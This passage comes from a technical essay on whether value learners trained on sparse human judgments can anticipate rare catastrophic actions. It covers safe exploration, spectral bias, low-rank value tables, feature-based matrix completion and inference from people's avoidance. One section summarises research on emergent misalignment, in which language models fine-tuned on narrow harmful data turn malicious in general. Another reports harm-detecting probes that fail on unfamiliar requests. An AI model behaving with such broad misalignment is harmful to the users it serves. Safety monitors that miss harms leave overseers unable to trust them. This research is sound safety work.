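3. Among the certified actions, it considers those that might be the best and those that might help it certify more. It tries the most uncertain of these and updates the model.

Suppose that *x*′ is a catastrophe, with a value below *h*. An action at distance *d* from it must be worth less than *h* + L*d*, so a correct lower bound for that action is also below *h* + L*d*, and the test in the second step fails. SafeOpt will therefore never try the catastrophe, even if nobody has ever observed it. It doesn't need to locate the catastrophe, because it tries only actions that it can show to be safe. This is a counterexample to the argument that smoothness-based learners must take unseen catastrophic actions.

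The drawback is slow progress. With L = 1,010 and a threshold of 0, an action worth 1 certifies only the actions within 0.001 of it. SafeOpt also can't cross a region of unsafe actions, so it may never reach a good action surrounded by them. In the table with one bad cell, where every cell is equally far from every other, judging one cell would certify no others.

### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

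SafeOpt's guarantee needs a correct L and correct lower bounds. The lower bounds depend on the *RKHS norm*, which grows with a function's size and how rapidly it wiggles. To choose β properly, a user has to know an upper limit on this norm for a function nobody has seen yet.

According to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, every implementation they knew of had skipped this step and simply set β to a number such as 2, 3 or 4. They tested what happens by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on one artificial function, with a correct Lipschitz constant throughout:

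| How they set the lower bounds | Runs that tried an unsafe input |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with a norm of 2.5, well below the true one | 1,338 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |

The formula was supposed to allow failures in at most 1% of runs, or 100 runs. The experiment shows how quickly the guarantee fails when an assumption is wrong. It doesn't show how often such an algorithm would hit an isolated catastrophe, because the unsafe inputs in this test weren't rare. The threshold was only 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average.

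Guessing a very high norm doesn't solve the problem either, because SafeOpt may then certify no new actions as safe. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive a limit on the norm from realistic knowledge about a problem. They conclude that algorithms relying on such a limit can't currently be guaranteed safe in practice.

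Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, a variant that uses only the Lipschitz constant *L* and a limit *E* on the measurement error. It certifies *x*′ if a measured value *y* at *x* satisfies *y* − *E* − *L* × (distance from *x* to *x*′) ≥ *h*. If *L* and *E* are correct, LoSBO is safe with certainty. Engineers can often make a reasonable estimate of how fast a physical quantity changes. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) applied the method to a safety-critical problem in vehicle control.

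But someone still has to supply L. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating it from data requires trying inputs, which must already be safe. An isolated catastrophe makes L harder to estimate because the data don't include the function's steepest slope, so a learner that has seen only 1s would estimate L as 0.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the RKHS norm from data. Their algorithm generates many random functions that agree with the observations, computes their norms, and uses one near the top of the range. The proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random ones. That may be reasonable for most engineering problems. But the assumption fails if the true function has a narrow pit of a kind that the random functions rarely have, which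 is the case that matters here.

More recent work still starts from similar assumptions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent explore until its accumulated cost, plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost, reaches a limit, and then hands control to a cautious policy. Its safety proof requires known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the norm, and a cautious policy that is itself safe. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), β is again a fixed number that the user must choose large enough. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if the model cannot express the true system, the guarantee applies to the closest approximation it can express. A system with a pit might therefore be certified using an approximation that leaves the pit out.

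*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that nobody can certify a policy as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown system. In these methods, the user supplies the assumption that values don't drop sharply between data points.

### Spectral bias: networks fit broad patterns first

Users don't choose a Lipschitz constant for a neural network, but training favours smooth functions anyway. We can write any reasonable function as a sum of waves, where low frequencies describe broad trends and high frequencies describe sharp local changes. *Spectral bias* is the tendency of networks to learn the low frequencies first. *Spectral methods* (2026) credits two groups with discovering it at about the same time. One group also found that random changes to a network's parameters disturb the low frequencies less, which suggests that further training might damage a sharp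 feature more easily than a broad one.

Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, explain the effect with an equation that holds for very wide networks. The error splits into components, and after *t* training steps the error in component *i* is

error at step *t* = e^(−ηλᵢ*t*) × error at the start

where η is the step size and λᵢ depends on the network's design. In ordinary networks λ falls rapidly as frequency rises. If it is a hundred times smaller for one component than for another, the network needs a hundred times as many steps to reduce that component's error by the same factor.

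In a small test problem, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and each of two actions moves the agent according to a jagged rule. A four-layer network badly underfitted the true Q-values after 400 passes of training. It still underfitted when trained directly on the correct values, and so did a twelve-layer network. The original network fitted well after 2,000 passes, so it had been large enough but needed more training. When the inputs were first converted into a mixture of waves, called Fourier features, a network fitted the Q-values perfectly in 400 passes.

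How much spectral bias hides a catastrophe depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose that one number describes each action, and that the data include plenty of judgments from a pit that is 101 deep and 0.02 wide. A network that cannot yet resolve anything narrower than 0.2 will smear the pit into a dip about 5 deep. An action that should be worth −100 then looks like −4, which is still low enough to deter an agent that can get 1 elsewhere. But if ten numbers describe each action, smearing a pit over ten times its radius spreads it over 10¹⁰ times its volume. The remaining dip is about a billionth of a point deep, which is too shallow to deter the agent.

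Sharp changes in value continue to cause trouble in recent systems:

- *CACTO-BIC* (2026), a method for training robot controllers, reports that value networks make their largest errors near sudden jumps. It trains a second network to predict those errors, so that the robot can collect more data there.
- *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a network built from sine waves that had to learn which flight states would let a drone pass safely through a gate. Its output rippled and completely failed to match the true values near the gate, where they mattered most. A network with piecewise-linear units did better.
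- *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that high-frequency error often remains after the training loss has stopped improving noticeably, so a flat loss curve doesn't show that a network has learned the sharp features. Piecewise-linear units weaken the bias, because they allow kinks.

Making networks more sensitive to high frequencies can also make them fit noise. In *Beyond ReLU* (2025), richer features helped an agent on Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-part pendulum and the Q-function is complicated. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the same features fitted the noise in the training targets, and performance collapsed.

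*ConDR* (2026) instead trains a network to mark too many states as dangerous rather than too few. The network learns from equations of motion which states lead to failure. This works because the designers have already specified what counts as failure and how the system moves, which a learner with only a sample of judgments doesn't know.

### Memorizing a single example

Spectral bias slows a large network's learning of an isolated example but doesn't prevent it. Every λ in the equation above is positive, so with enough training, every component of the error on the training data shrinks toward zero. Large networks can even memorize random labels. If the data includes an action with a value of −100 and training continues for long enough, the network can output −100 for that action.

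After a network memorizes one catastrophe, its predictions for similar actions depend on how far a training step on one input changes its outputs for others. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal show that this influence spreads widely in ordinary networks. Memorizing one catastrophe therefore also lowers the value estimates for similar actions. The influence is more local with Fourier features, so a network that is better at representing a narrow drop in value gives less warning about similar actions.

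If the data contain no evidence of a catastrophe, the network has nothing to memorize, and spectral bias makes it more likely to extend the surrounding values smoothly.

### How planning spreads a catastrophe

A catastrophe that takes up one cell in a table of rewards can affect many cells in a table of Q-values, because Q-values include later rewards. For example, suppose the safe action earns 1 and leaves the agent in the same state, while the fatal action earns −100 and ends the episode. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward two steps later counts 0.81 times as much as an immediate one.

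With perfect control, the agent always takes the safe action, and the state is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A neighbouring state that earns 1 and leads only to this one is also worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so its value does not reveal the fatal action.

Now suppose that the agent has a 5% chance at each step of slipping into the fatal action by accident. The value *V* of the state satisfies

*V* = 0.95 × (1 + 0.9*V*) + 0.05 × (−100)

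which gives *V* = −4.05/0.145, or about −27.9. The state that leads only to it is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−27.9), or about −24.1. In a long corridor with no exits, a state *n* steps away is worth about 10 − 37.9 × 0.9ⁿ, which is negative up to twelve steps from the danger.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how likely a slip is:

| Chance of slipping per step | Value of the dangerous state | Value of a state that leads only to it |
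|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5% | −27.9 | −24.1 |

If the agent slips one time in a million, the dangerous state is worth 9.999, and no realistic sample of judgments would reveal the difference. So a very reliable agent gets less warning from neighbouring states than a clumsy one does.

A state's value also depends on the exits available. If the agent only passes through the dangerous state once and then reaches safety, that state is worth 4.5 instead of −27.9. If the neighbouring state has a second action that leads straight to safety, a sensible agent takes it and the state is worth 10 again. The danger then lowers only the Q-value of the action that leads towards it.

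Danger can also spread without slips, when an agent can't stop in time. A car moving at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. At that speed, every state within 75 metres of a wall is therefore disastrous, even for a perfect driver.

In all these cases, though, planning only spreads a loss that the agent already knows about. If the learner thinks the fatal action is as good as the safe one, a slip appears harmless and every state still appears to be worth 10. Planning can also help a learner if the people who supply the judgments look ahead. A person who knows about the wall will give lower ratings to the states that lead to it, so the data will contain those ratings even if nobody has ever crashed.

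Planning also doesn't always make values smoother. In the test problem of Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, the Q-function gained high-frequency content as the agent planned further ahead, so the values of nearby states became less alike. *CACTO-BIC* describes jumps in value at the borders between regions from which a robot settles into different solutions. These results fit with the corridor because states can be near each other along the agent's possible paths or only in their descriptions. Planning spreads a loss backwards along those paths, to states from which the agent can reach the danger. If two states have almost identical descriptions but one leads to the danger and the other to safety, planning drives their values apart. So planning widens a catastrophe for a learner whose representation puts states close together when they lead to the same places.

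### What the measured rank of Q-matrices shows

Experiments support the idea that values have low rank. Yang and colleagues, who found an approximate rank of 7 for the pendulum, reported low rank in all four control tasks they tried and in more than 40 of 57 Atari video games. For some of the games, they trained a network to play, picked 32 game states at random, and put the network's Q-values for the 18 possible actions into a 32-by-18 table. They repeated this 10,000 times per game. The typical rank was about 2 for Frostbite and Krull, 5 for Alien and 10 for Seaquest, out of a possible 18. The Q-values are the network's estimates, so part of the simplicity may come from the network and not the game.

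Approximate rank here means the smallest number *k* of layers that together hold at least 99% of the sum of squares:

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ 0.99

The exact rank can be much higher than the approximate rank. For example, the table of dial settings has an exact rank of 1,000 but an approximate rank of 3.

A single catastrophic cell can easily fit within the remaining 1%. In a table the size of the pendulum's, with 2.5 million cells, one cell can be almost 159 times as large as the others before it holds 1% of the sum of squares. In the table of 1s with one −100, the second layer holds 1.008% of the sum of squares, just over the limit, so the approximate rank is 2. If the bad cell were worth −99, the approximate rank would be 1, the same as for a table with no catastrophe.

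*Uncertainty-aware Low-Rank Q-Matrix Estimation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a stricter measure that adds up the singular values instead of their squares. In the same table of 1s, this measure would detect a bad cell of about −10 or worse but would still miss a −1. Neither measure can show whether an extra layer comes from one terrible cell or from small differences all over the table.

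The weak layers matter because low-rank methods discard them. *Tensor and Matrix Low-Rank Value-Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Rozada, Paternain and Marques, 2022) analyses a planner that keeps only the strongest layers after every update. This minimises the total squared error for a given rank. But keeping only the strongest layer of the example table changes the bad cell from −100 to 0.82, even though the planner had the whole table. The paper also proves a bound for single cells. If the cut changes no cell by more than *B* in any round, the final error in every cell is at most *B*/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount. With a discount of 0.9, the bound is 10*B*, and *B* would be about 101 in this example.

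Another reason not to read too much into the low ranks in the control tasks is that their reward functions were simple to begin with. The pendulum's reward is a term for the angle plus a term for the force applied, so its table of rewards by state and action has rank 2 before any planning. In two of the other tasks, driving a car up a hill and bringing a sliding brick to rest, the reward depends only on the state, so the rank is 1. None of these three reward tables contains an isolated catastrophe, so the low ranks in these tasks don't show what the Q-values would look like in a task that has one.

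## Whether catastrophes are isolated in the representation a learner uses

Suppose the learner in the running example also knew that situation 412 involves a database with no backup, and that action 90 erases databases. The bad cell would then belong to a group of similar cases, and people may have judged some of those.

### Completing a table with descriptions

Matrix completion with side information makes this idea precise. The learner gets a list of features for every situation and every action, and assumes that value depends only on those features:

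value = *x*ᵀ*Zy*

Here *x* lists the features of the situation, *y* lists the features of the action, and *Z* is a small table with one number for each pair of features. The learner only has to estimate *Z*.

Suppose that *x* consists of a constant 1 and the answer to "is there no backup?", and *y* of a constant 1 and the answer to "does it erase data?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then *Z* has four cells, and four judgments can determine it:

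| Judged case | No backup | Erases data | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a file that has a backup | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Erasing a file that has a backup | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Renaming the only copy of a family's photos | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Erasing the only copy of a family's photos | 1 | 1 | −100 |

The only *Z* that fits assigns a baseline of 1, adds 0 for either feature alone, and adds −101 when both are present. An agent then considers erasing a company's customer database, which has no backup. Nobody has judged anything involving this database, but both features are present, so the learner predicts 1 − 101 = −100.

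Next, the agent considers restarting a server. The server has a backup and restarting it erases nothing, so the learner predicts 1. But the server runs the alarms on a hospital ward, and a patient dies while it is off. The learner's list of features doesn't include whether somebody's life depends on the server, so more judgments about files and databases wouldn't help.

The rectangle rule could also predict a catastrophe, but it needed judged cells in the same row and the same column. A learner that uses features can make the prediction without judged cells in either. *Fast and Sample Efficient Inductive Matrix Completion via Multi-Phase Procrustes Flow* (2018) explains that researchers call matrix completion with features "inductive" because it extends to cases with no observations.

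The same two features would help in a full-sized table. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 situations lack a backup and 30 of 1,000 actions erase data, so 600 cells are worth −100. A random sample of 50,000 judgments will include about 30 of these cells. A learner without features would see only 1s in about four of the 20 dangerous situations, so it could not recognize them as dangerous. A learner with the features would get all 600 cells right. According to *Fast Exact Matrix Completion* (2019), if the features are perfectly predictive, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the table's size.

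*Sample-efficient inductive matrix completion with noise and inexact side-information* (Yang and Ma, 2026) proves a similar result for noisy judgments. Its bound replaces the size of the table, *n*, with the number of features times their coherence. For a single yes-or-no feature that holds in *k* of *n* situations (at most half of them), this product is *n*/*k*. If 20 of 1,000 situations lack a backup, the product is 50, but if only one does, it is 1,000 and the feature doesn't lower the bound. So a feature helps only if many situations share it. For example, the feature "is situation 412" would describe the bad cell perfectly but be useless for predicting it.

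Yang and Ma's theorem also requires the value matrix itself to have low coherence. For the table with 600 catastrophic cells, their bound exceeds 5 million judgments even ignoring its constant factor, although the table has only a million cells and four numbers determine all of them. The bound therefore greatly overestimates the judgments needed in this case, and the theorem gives no guarantee for rare catastrophes even when the features are exactly right.

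Yang and Ma show that incomplete features add an error to the estimate that, in general, no method can avoid. They also propose a compromise that favours patterns the features can express but allows others. Because it handles those other patterns by ordinary matrix completion, it would miss the hospital server too.

### Similarity to actions that people have judged

Some learners use a similarity score for each pair of actions instead of a list of features. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, analysed a simple case in which people have judged two actions and a new action is equally similar to both. The learner's estimate for the new action is

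*c*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (*s* + *p*)

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the judged values, *c* is the similarity of the new action to each judged one, *p* is the similarity of the judged actions to each other, and *s* is the similarity of an action to itself. Suppose that both judged actions are worth −100, *s* is 1 and *p* is 0.8. If *c* is 0.8, the estimate is −89. If *c* is 0.1, it is −11, and if *c* is 0, it is 0, which is what this learner assumes about actions unlike any it has seen. The same two judgments can therefore give a strong warning or none.

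Their analysis also suggests that errors in *c* do more damage than equally large errors in *p*. In their experiments, agents chose among described actions and received feedback for 1,000 rounds. Agents whose similarity scores were closer to people's took fewer harmful actions while they learned. This supports the idea that human-like representations make harm easier to anticipate. But each round offered ten of only 50 actions, so each action appeared about 200 times and none was rare.

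### Whether values have few dimensions

A short list of features could cover most catastrophes if people cared about only a few things. Some alignment researchers argue that values had better be like this, because otherwise machines could never learn them. They rely on a theorem by Abbeel and Ng about learning from an expert's behaviour. If the expert's reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features, then

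*m* = 2*k* / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2*k*/δ)

demonstrations are enough to perform within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ, where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this is about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features, and 120 million for ten. The advocates suggest that human values do pass through a narrow bottleneck, because the brain has a limited number of channels for innate rewards. They add that lossy compression of this kind would explain why people's values are inconsistent.

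The calculation doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not a necessary one. It also assumes the features are known, whereas the problem with the hospital server was that nobody had listed the right feature. Critics of the bottleneck argument object instead that simple innate rewards need not produce simple values, because people's values also depend on a lifetime of complicated experience. Even if values must have few dimensions to be learned, that isn't evidence that they have few.

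Preference data provide some direct evidence. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) analyzed 18,319 conversations in which a user had picked the better of two chatbot replies. The language model GPT-4o suggested reasons for each choice, which gave 4,469 distinct preferences, and then grouped these into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the conversations, and report that these capture over 89% of the variation in preferences. When 50 human raters explained a sample of the choices, they picked "other reasons" only 8% of the time.

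The 89% measures coverage, not variance, and is probably a share of the dataset. The paper also describes it as a share of the distinct preferences, but its tables place only 2,752 of those 4,469 (62%) in the 21 categories. The categories include clarity, thoroughness and humour. None concerns harm, partly because the instructions told GPT-4o to give "stylistic" reasons. The 1% threshold also removed any concern that came up in fewer than 184 conversations, so a concern about rare catastrophes was very unlikely to remain.

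In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took about 550,000 pairs of replies and subtracted reward models' internal features for the rejected reply from those for the chosen one. They computed the *principal components*, the directions along which these differences vary most, and used each component to score replies. In the larger of two reward models, scores from the first component favored the better reply 87% of the time on a standard benchmark, slightly more often than a scorer trained in the usual way. Most of the other good components were among the first 40.

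The first component also did best or tied for best on the benchmark's safety questions in both reward models, so at least ordinary safety judgments don't depend on a weak component. But the best component for linguistic creativity in the larger model was the 38th, so a weak component can still carry something people care about. Luo and colleagues tested only the first 100 of 4,096 components, and a concern that matters in only a handful of pairs could easily lie in the components they didn't test.

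Low rank can also refer to differences between people. In *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), each row of the table is a user and each column is a prompt with a reply. The method learns a few basic reward functions and treats each user's preferences as a weighted mixture of them, so a new user needs to give only a few judgments. But if everyone had identical preferences, this table would have rank 1, however irregular those preferences were. So a catastrophe that everyone abhors could be isolated among the actions without raising the rank.

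### Why explained variance says little about catastrophes

If a few components explained 89% of the variance in a table of values, the remaining 11% could consist of small differences in taste, or of a few disasters like the −100 in the running example, which accounts for only about 1% of its table's sum of squares. If a million ordinary cells have a typical size of 1, the unexplained 11% could come from twelve cells worth −100, or a single cell worth about −350.

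The calculation also assumes that the catastrophes are in the data. Researchers compute principal components from the cases people have judged, so a catastrophe that nobody has judged doesn't affect the share of variance explained.

A representation with few dimensions can still help a learner anticipate a catastrophe if the catastrophe lies along one of them. Erasing the customer database was predictable because it shared its features with a lesser loss, not because those features explained much of the variance. We therefore need to know whether learners represent very different harms similarly.

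### A shared direction for harm in language models

A language model turns text into lists of numbers called *activations*. A *direction* is a weighted combination of these numbers, and researchers can measure how far any text lies along it. If very different harms lie along the same direction, a value learner built on the model could assign low value to that direction and so predict that a harm is bad even if nobody has judged it.

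Much of the evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Researchers first saw this after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found it under many other training conditions. If the model stored each kind of harm separately, we would have little reason to expect training it on insecure code to produce malicious answers about other subjects.

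*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that a direction found in one misaligned version of a Qwen model could also be used to reduce bad behaviour in versions trained on other data. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that training on different narrow tasks changes a model's parameters in similar ways.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components. They trained three copies of a small model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. In each copy they ranked 368 attention heads (components that move information between words) by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. The researchers then replaced the output of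 each copy's top five heads with that of the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Replacing random heads from the same layers had little effect on average. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

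Producing harm and recognizing it may involve different parts of a model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified a very small set of parameters that supports harmful answers. When they used one type of harm to find these parameters, disabling them also reduced harmful answers of other types. The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. A value learner depends on recognition, so evidence about how models produce harmful answers is only indirectly relevant to how the learner represents catastrophes.

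*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) studies recognition more directly, by following a learned harm direction through the layers of four models. Harmful prompts move steadily along this direction in the middle layers, while harmless ones show no consistent drift. The pattern holds across categories of harm.

Other results suggest several directions rather than one:

- *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a draft, compares directions from six misaligned models and finds three groups. The directions for bad medical advice and for profane or malicious replies are about 100 degrees apart, so they have almost nothing in common.
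- *HarmThoughts* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning.
- In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), one of four models, Gemma, spreads its information about self-harm across many dimensions.
- *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* finds that misalignment spreads more readily between prompts with a similar underlying structure.

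A value learner would do nearly as well with a few directions as with one, provided that people have judged some lesser harm along each.

A single direction also doesn't mean that harm is a simple concept. A chess program may sum up a position in one number, but computing that number takes the whole program. Similarly, a model's harm direction is useful only because the rest of the model has learned from an enormous amount of text what counts as harm. The concept's size is limited, since a model with 8 billion parameters fits everything it has learned into about 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, but that still leaves a lot of room for a complicated concept.

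This complexity matters less to a value learner if the model has already learned the concept, because a few judgments may then be enough to attach a low value to it. But the learner then depends on what the model learned before anyone supplied a judgment. If the model doesn't represent some kind of harm as harmful, the harm direction won't detect it. A direction that separates harmful text from harmless text also may not separate a harm worth −1 from one worth −100.

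### When the learner picks up the wrong feature

Even if a model has the right feature, training may attach value to a different one. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested this with examples in which a deeper value and a superficial feature always went together. For instance, a user might always choose formally worded options that avoid harm over informally worded ones that promote justice. The model then had to predict whether the same user would choose an informal option that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

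On average, nine models chose the option with the user's deeper value 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Forty examples worked no better than a handful. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the figure to 33%, while having them reason step by step before choosing lowered it to 25%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

The examples fit both explanations equally well, so the models didn't misread the data. The benchmark measures which explanation a model prefers when both fit, and Ashkinaze and colleagues describe it as a worst case. The models did well when the researchers told them which values were at stake, so they seem to have trouble inferring the value from the choices. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may behave differently.

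Something similar happens with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish one collection of harmful requests from one of harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections, but they detected only between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

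The researchers then rewrote harmful requests to ask for something harmless in the same phrasing, such as how to make bread instead of a bomb. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned to detect how the harmful requests were phrased. The activations may still have contained information about harm, but the probes could fit the training data without using it.

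Training on many kinds of harm seems to work better. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small classifier that learns from prompts on more than a dozen unsafe topics. To test it on unfamiliar harms, its developers removed four topics from the training data. The scores below combine how many unsafe prompts the classifier catches with how many of its alarms are correct, and 100 is perfect:

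| Topic | Topic included in training | Topic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and other illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The classifier handled three of the four withheld topics about as well as before, probably because no single phrasing could separate all the remaining unsafe topics from the safe prompts, so it had to learn something those unsafe topics shared. This is the best evidence here that a learner can recognize a category of harm missing from its data. The labels were only "safe" and "unsafe", so the experiment didn't test severity.

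A learner that doesn't generalize to a new category on its own may need only a few examples of it. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), a language model whose training had left out toxic text learned to detect it from a few examples in its prompt. This makes it easier to respond after the first cases of a new harm, but it doesn't help when the first case is already catastrophic.

### Harm by kind and harm by circumstance

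Copyright may have transferred badly because it depends on a fact that a request usually doesn't mention. Reprinting a poem is a violation only if the poem is still under copyright, and the request can look the same either way. By contrast, a description of a violent act usually makes the harm obvious.

Catastrophes differ in the same way. Some actions are harmful because of the kind of action they are. Anyone who read a description of draining a city's only reservoir would recognize it as a terrible idea, even if nobody had ever done it, and a learner with a good concept of harm might too. Other actions are harmful only because of a particular fact about the situation. Serving peanut sauce is normally fine, but it can kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy.

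A learner can predict the harm to the guest if the allergy is on record and the learner's features include that information. In the hospital server case, the fact may be on record, but the features leave it out. Better features would solve that problem.

If the learner has no access to the fact that a guest is allergic, better features can't help. The fatal dinner has the same description as all the harmless ones, so any learner must give them the same value. Suppose that one guest in 1,000 has an unmentioned allergy, and that dinner is worth 1 if it goes well and −100 if the guest dies. The correct average is about 0.9, and an agent that maximizes average value would serve the sauce unless it had a better alternative. If the death counts as −100,000, the average is about −99 and the agent would serve something else. The learner can therefore be cautious without knowing which guest is in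 danger, but only if it knows roughly how common such allergies are and how bad the outcome would be. Asking the guests might reveal who is allergic, but collecting more judgments about sauces wouldn't.

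## What people's avoidance reveals about dangerous actions

In the examples so far, people judged randomly chosen cells, so the bad cell was as likely to be in the data as any other. But many systems learn from records of what people did, and people avoid actions they expect to be disastrous, so the records contain few of them. This makes ordinary matrix completion less reliable, but it also means a gap in the data can be a sign that an action is dangerous.

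### Why the worst cells are the emptiest

Data are *missing completely at random* when every cell has the same chance of being in the data, as the uniform-sampling theorems assume. *N²* (2025), which describes a matrix-completion package, contrasts this with data *missing not at random*, where the chance depends on something the learner can't see and may be zero for some cells. With dangerous actions, the hidden factor is how bad people expect the action to be.

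In the previous section's table, 600 of a million cells are worth −100 because they combine erasing data with having no backup. A random sample of 5% contains about 30 of them. If people are a hundred times less likely to try these actions than others, each has a 0.05% chance of being in the data. The expected number then falls to 0.3, and the data have a 74% chance of containing none. If they contain none, even a learner with the two right features would probably predict 1 for all 600 cells, because it has never seen the features together.

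The usual remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of cells that rarely appear. Ma and Chen (2019), in *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion*, do it as follows:

1. They make a second table, the *mask*, with a 1 wherever the data contain a value and a 0 wherever they don't. The mask has no gaps.
2. They fit a simple table of probabilities to the mask, using a limit on the nuclear norm. This gives every cell an estimated probability *P* of being in the data.
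3. They complete the original table, but divide the squared error in each observed cell by that cell's *P*.

If the estimates of *P* are correct, the weighted error on average equals the error over the whole table. In the example, an observed catastrophe would get a weight of 2,000 and an ordinary cell a weight of about 20. But 74% of the time, the data contain no catastrophe to weight.

Ma and Chen tested the method on 290 people's ratings of 300 coats, training on ratings with non-random gaps and testing on ratings with random gaps. With the method, one completion algorithm's mean squared error fell from 1.064 to 0.998, but another's rose from 1.168 to 1.471. Their guarantee weakens as the smallest *P* shrinks, and they say it breaks down when a cell has no chance of being observed.

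The mask may be more useful than the weights for finding catastrophes. If people treated all cells alike, the chance of finding none of the 600 catastrophic cells in a 5% sample would be about 1 in 23 trillion. A learner that detects this empty block can confidently infer that people avoid the combination. It can't infer avoidance from a single empty cell, because any one cell has a 95% chance of being empty even if people don't avoid it.

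An empty block also doesn't show why people avoided the actions in it. Ma and Chen found blocks in the mask of a film-rating dataset too, partly because some users rate action and war films but not documentaries. Those missing ratings aren't evidence that documentaries are dangerous. To treat a gap as a warning, a learner needs some idea of what people would have done if the action were harmless.

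### A shortcut nobody takes

Suppose experienced couriers carry parcels between two buildings. A shortcut across a yard looks better to the learner than the usual route by 5 points of value, because it saves time. In 50 trips, nobody takes it. Either the shortcut has a drawback that the learner doesn't know about, or the couriers passed it up 50 times by chance.

A common model of noisy choice says that people pick an option with probability proportional to e^(β × value). The parameter β measures how reliably they choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. With two routes, this gives the formula used to train reward models, but with the difference in value multiplied by β. The chance that a courier takes a harmless shortcut is

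P(shortcut) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5β))

If the shortcut has a hidden cost of 100, its advantage of 5 becomes a disadvantage of 95. The last two columns show how many times more probable the couriers' refusals are with this hidden cost than without it:

| β | Chance of taking a harmless shortcut | After 1 refusal | After 50 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 51% | 1.5 | 300 million |
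| 0.1 | 62% | 2.6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 1 | 99.3% | 149 | 5 × 10¹⁰⁸ |

Unless the couriers choose completely at random, their 50 refusals are almost certainly not due to chance. The data therefore contain strong evidence against the shortcut, even though nobody has taken or rated it and it may be the only dangerous route in the city. So the argument's fourth premise, that the data contain no evidence of the catastrophe, can be false even when no outcome or rating is recorded for the catastrophic action.

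This evidence depends on the shortcut being attractive. Suppose a route through a basement looks worse than the usual one by 5 points. If it were harmless, a courier with β = 1 would take it only 0.7% of the time, so there would be a 71% chance that nobody took it in 50 trips. If it were deadly, that chance would be nearly 100%. Seeing nobody take it in 50 trips therefore favours a hidden danger by a factor of only 1.4. For a route that looks worse by 20 points, the factor differs from 1 by about one part in ten million, and for a route that no courier knows about, it is exactly 1.

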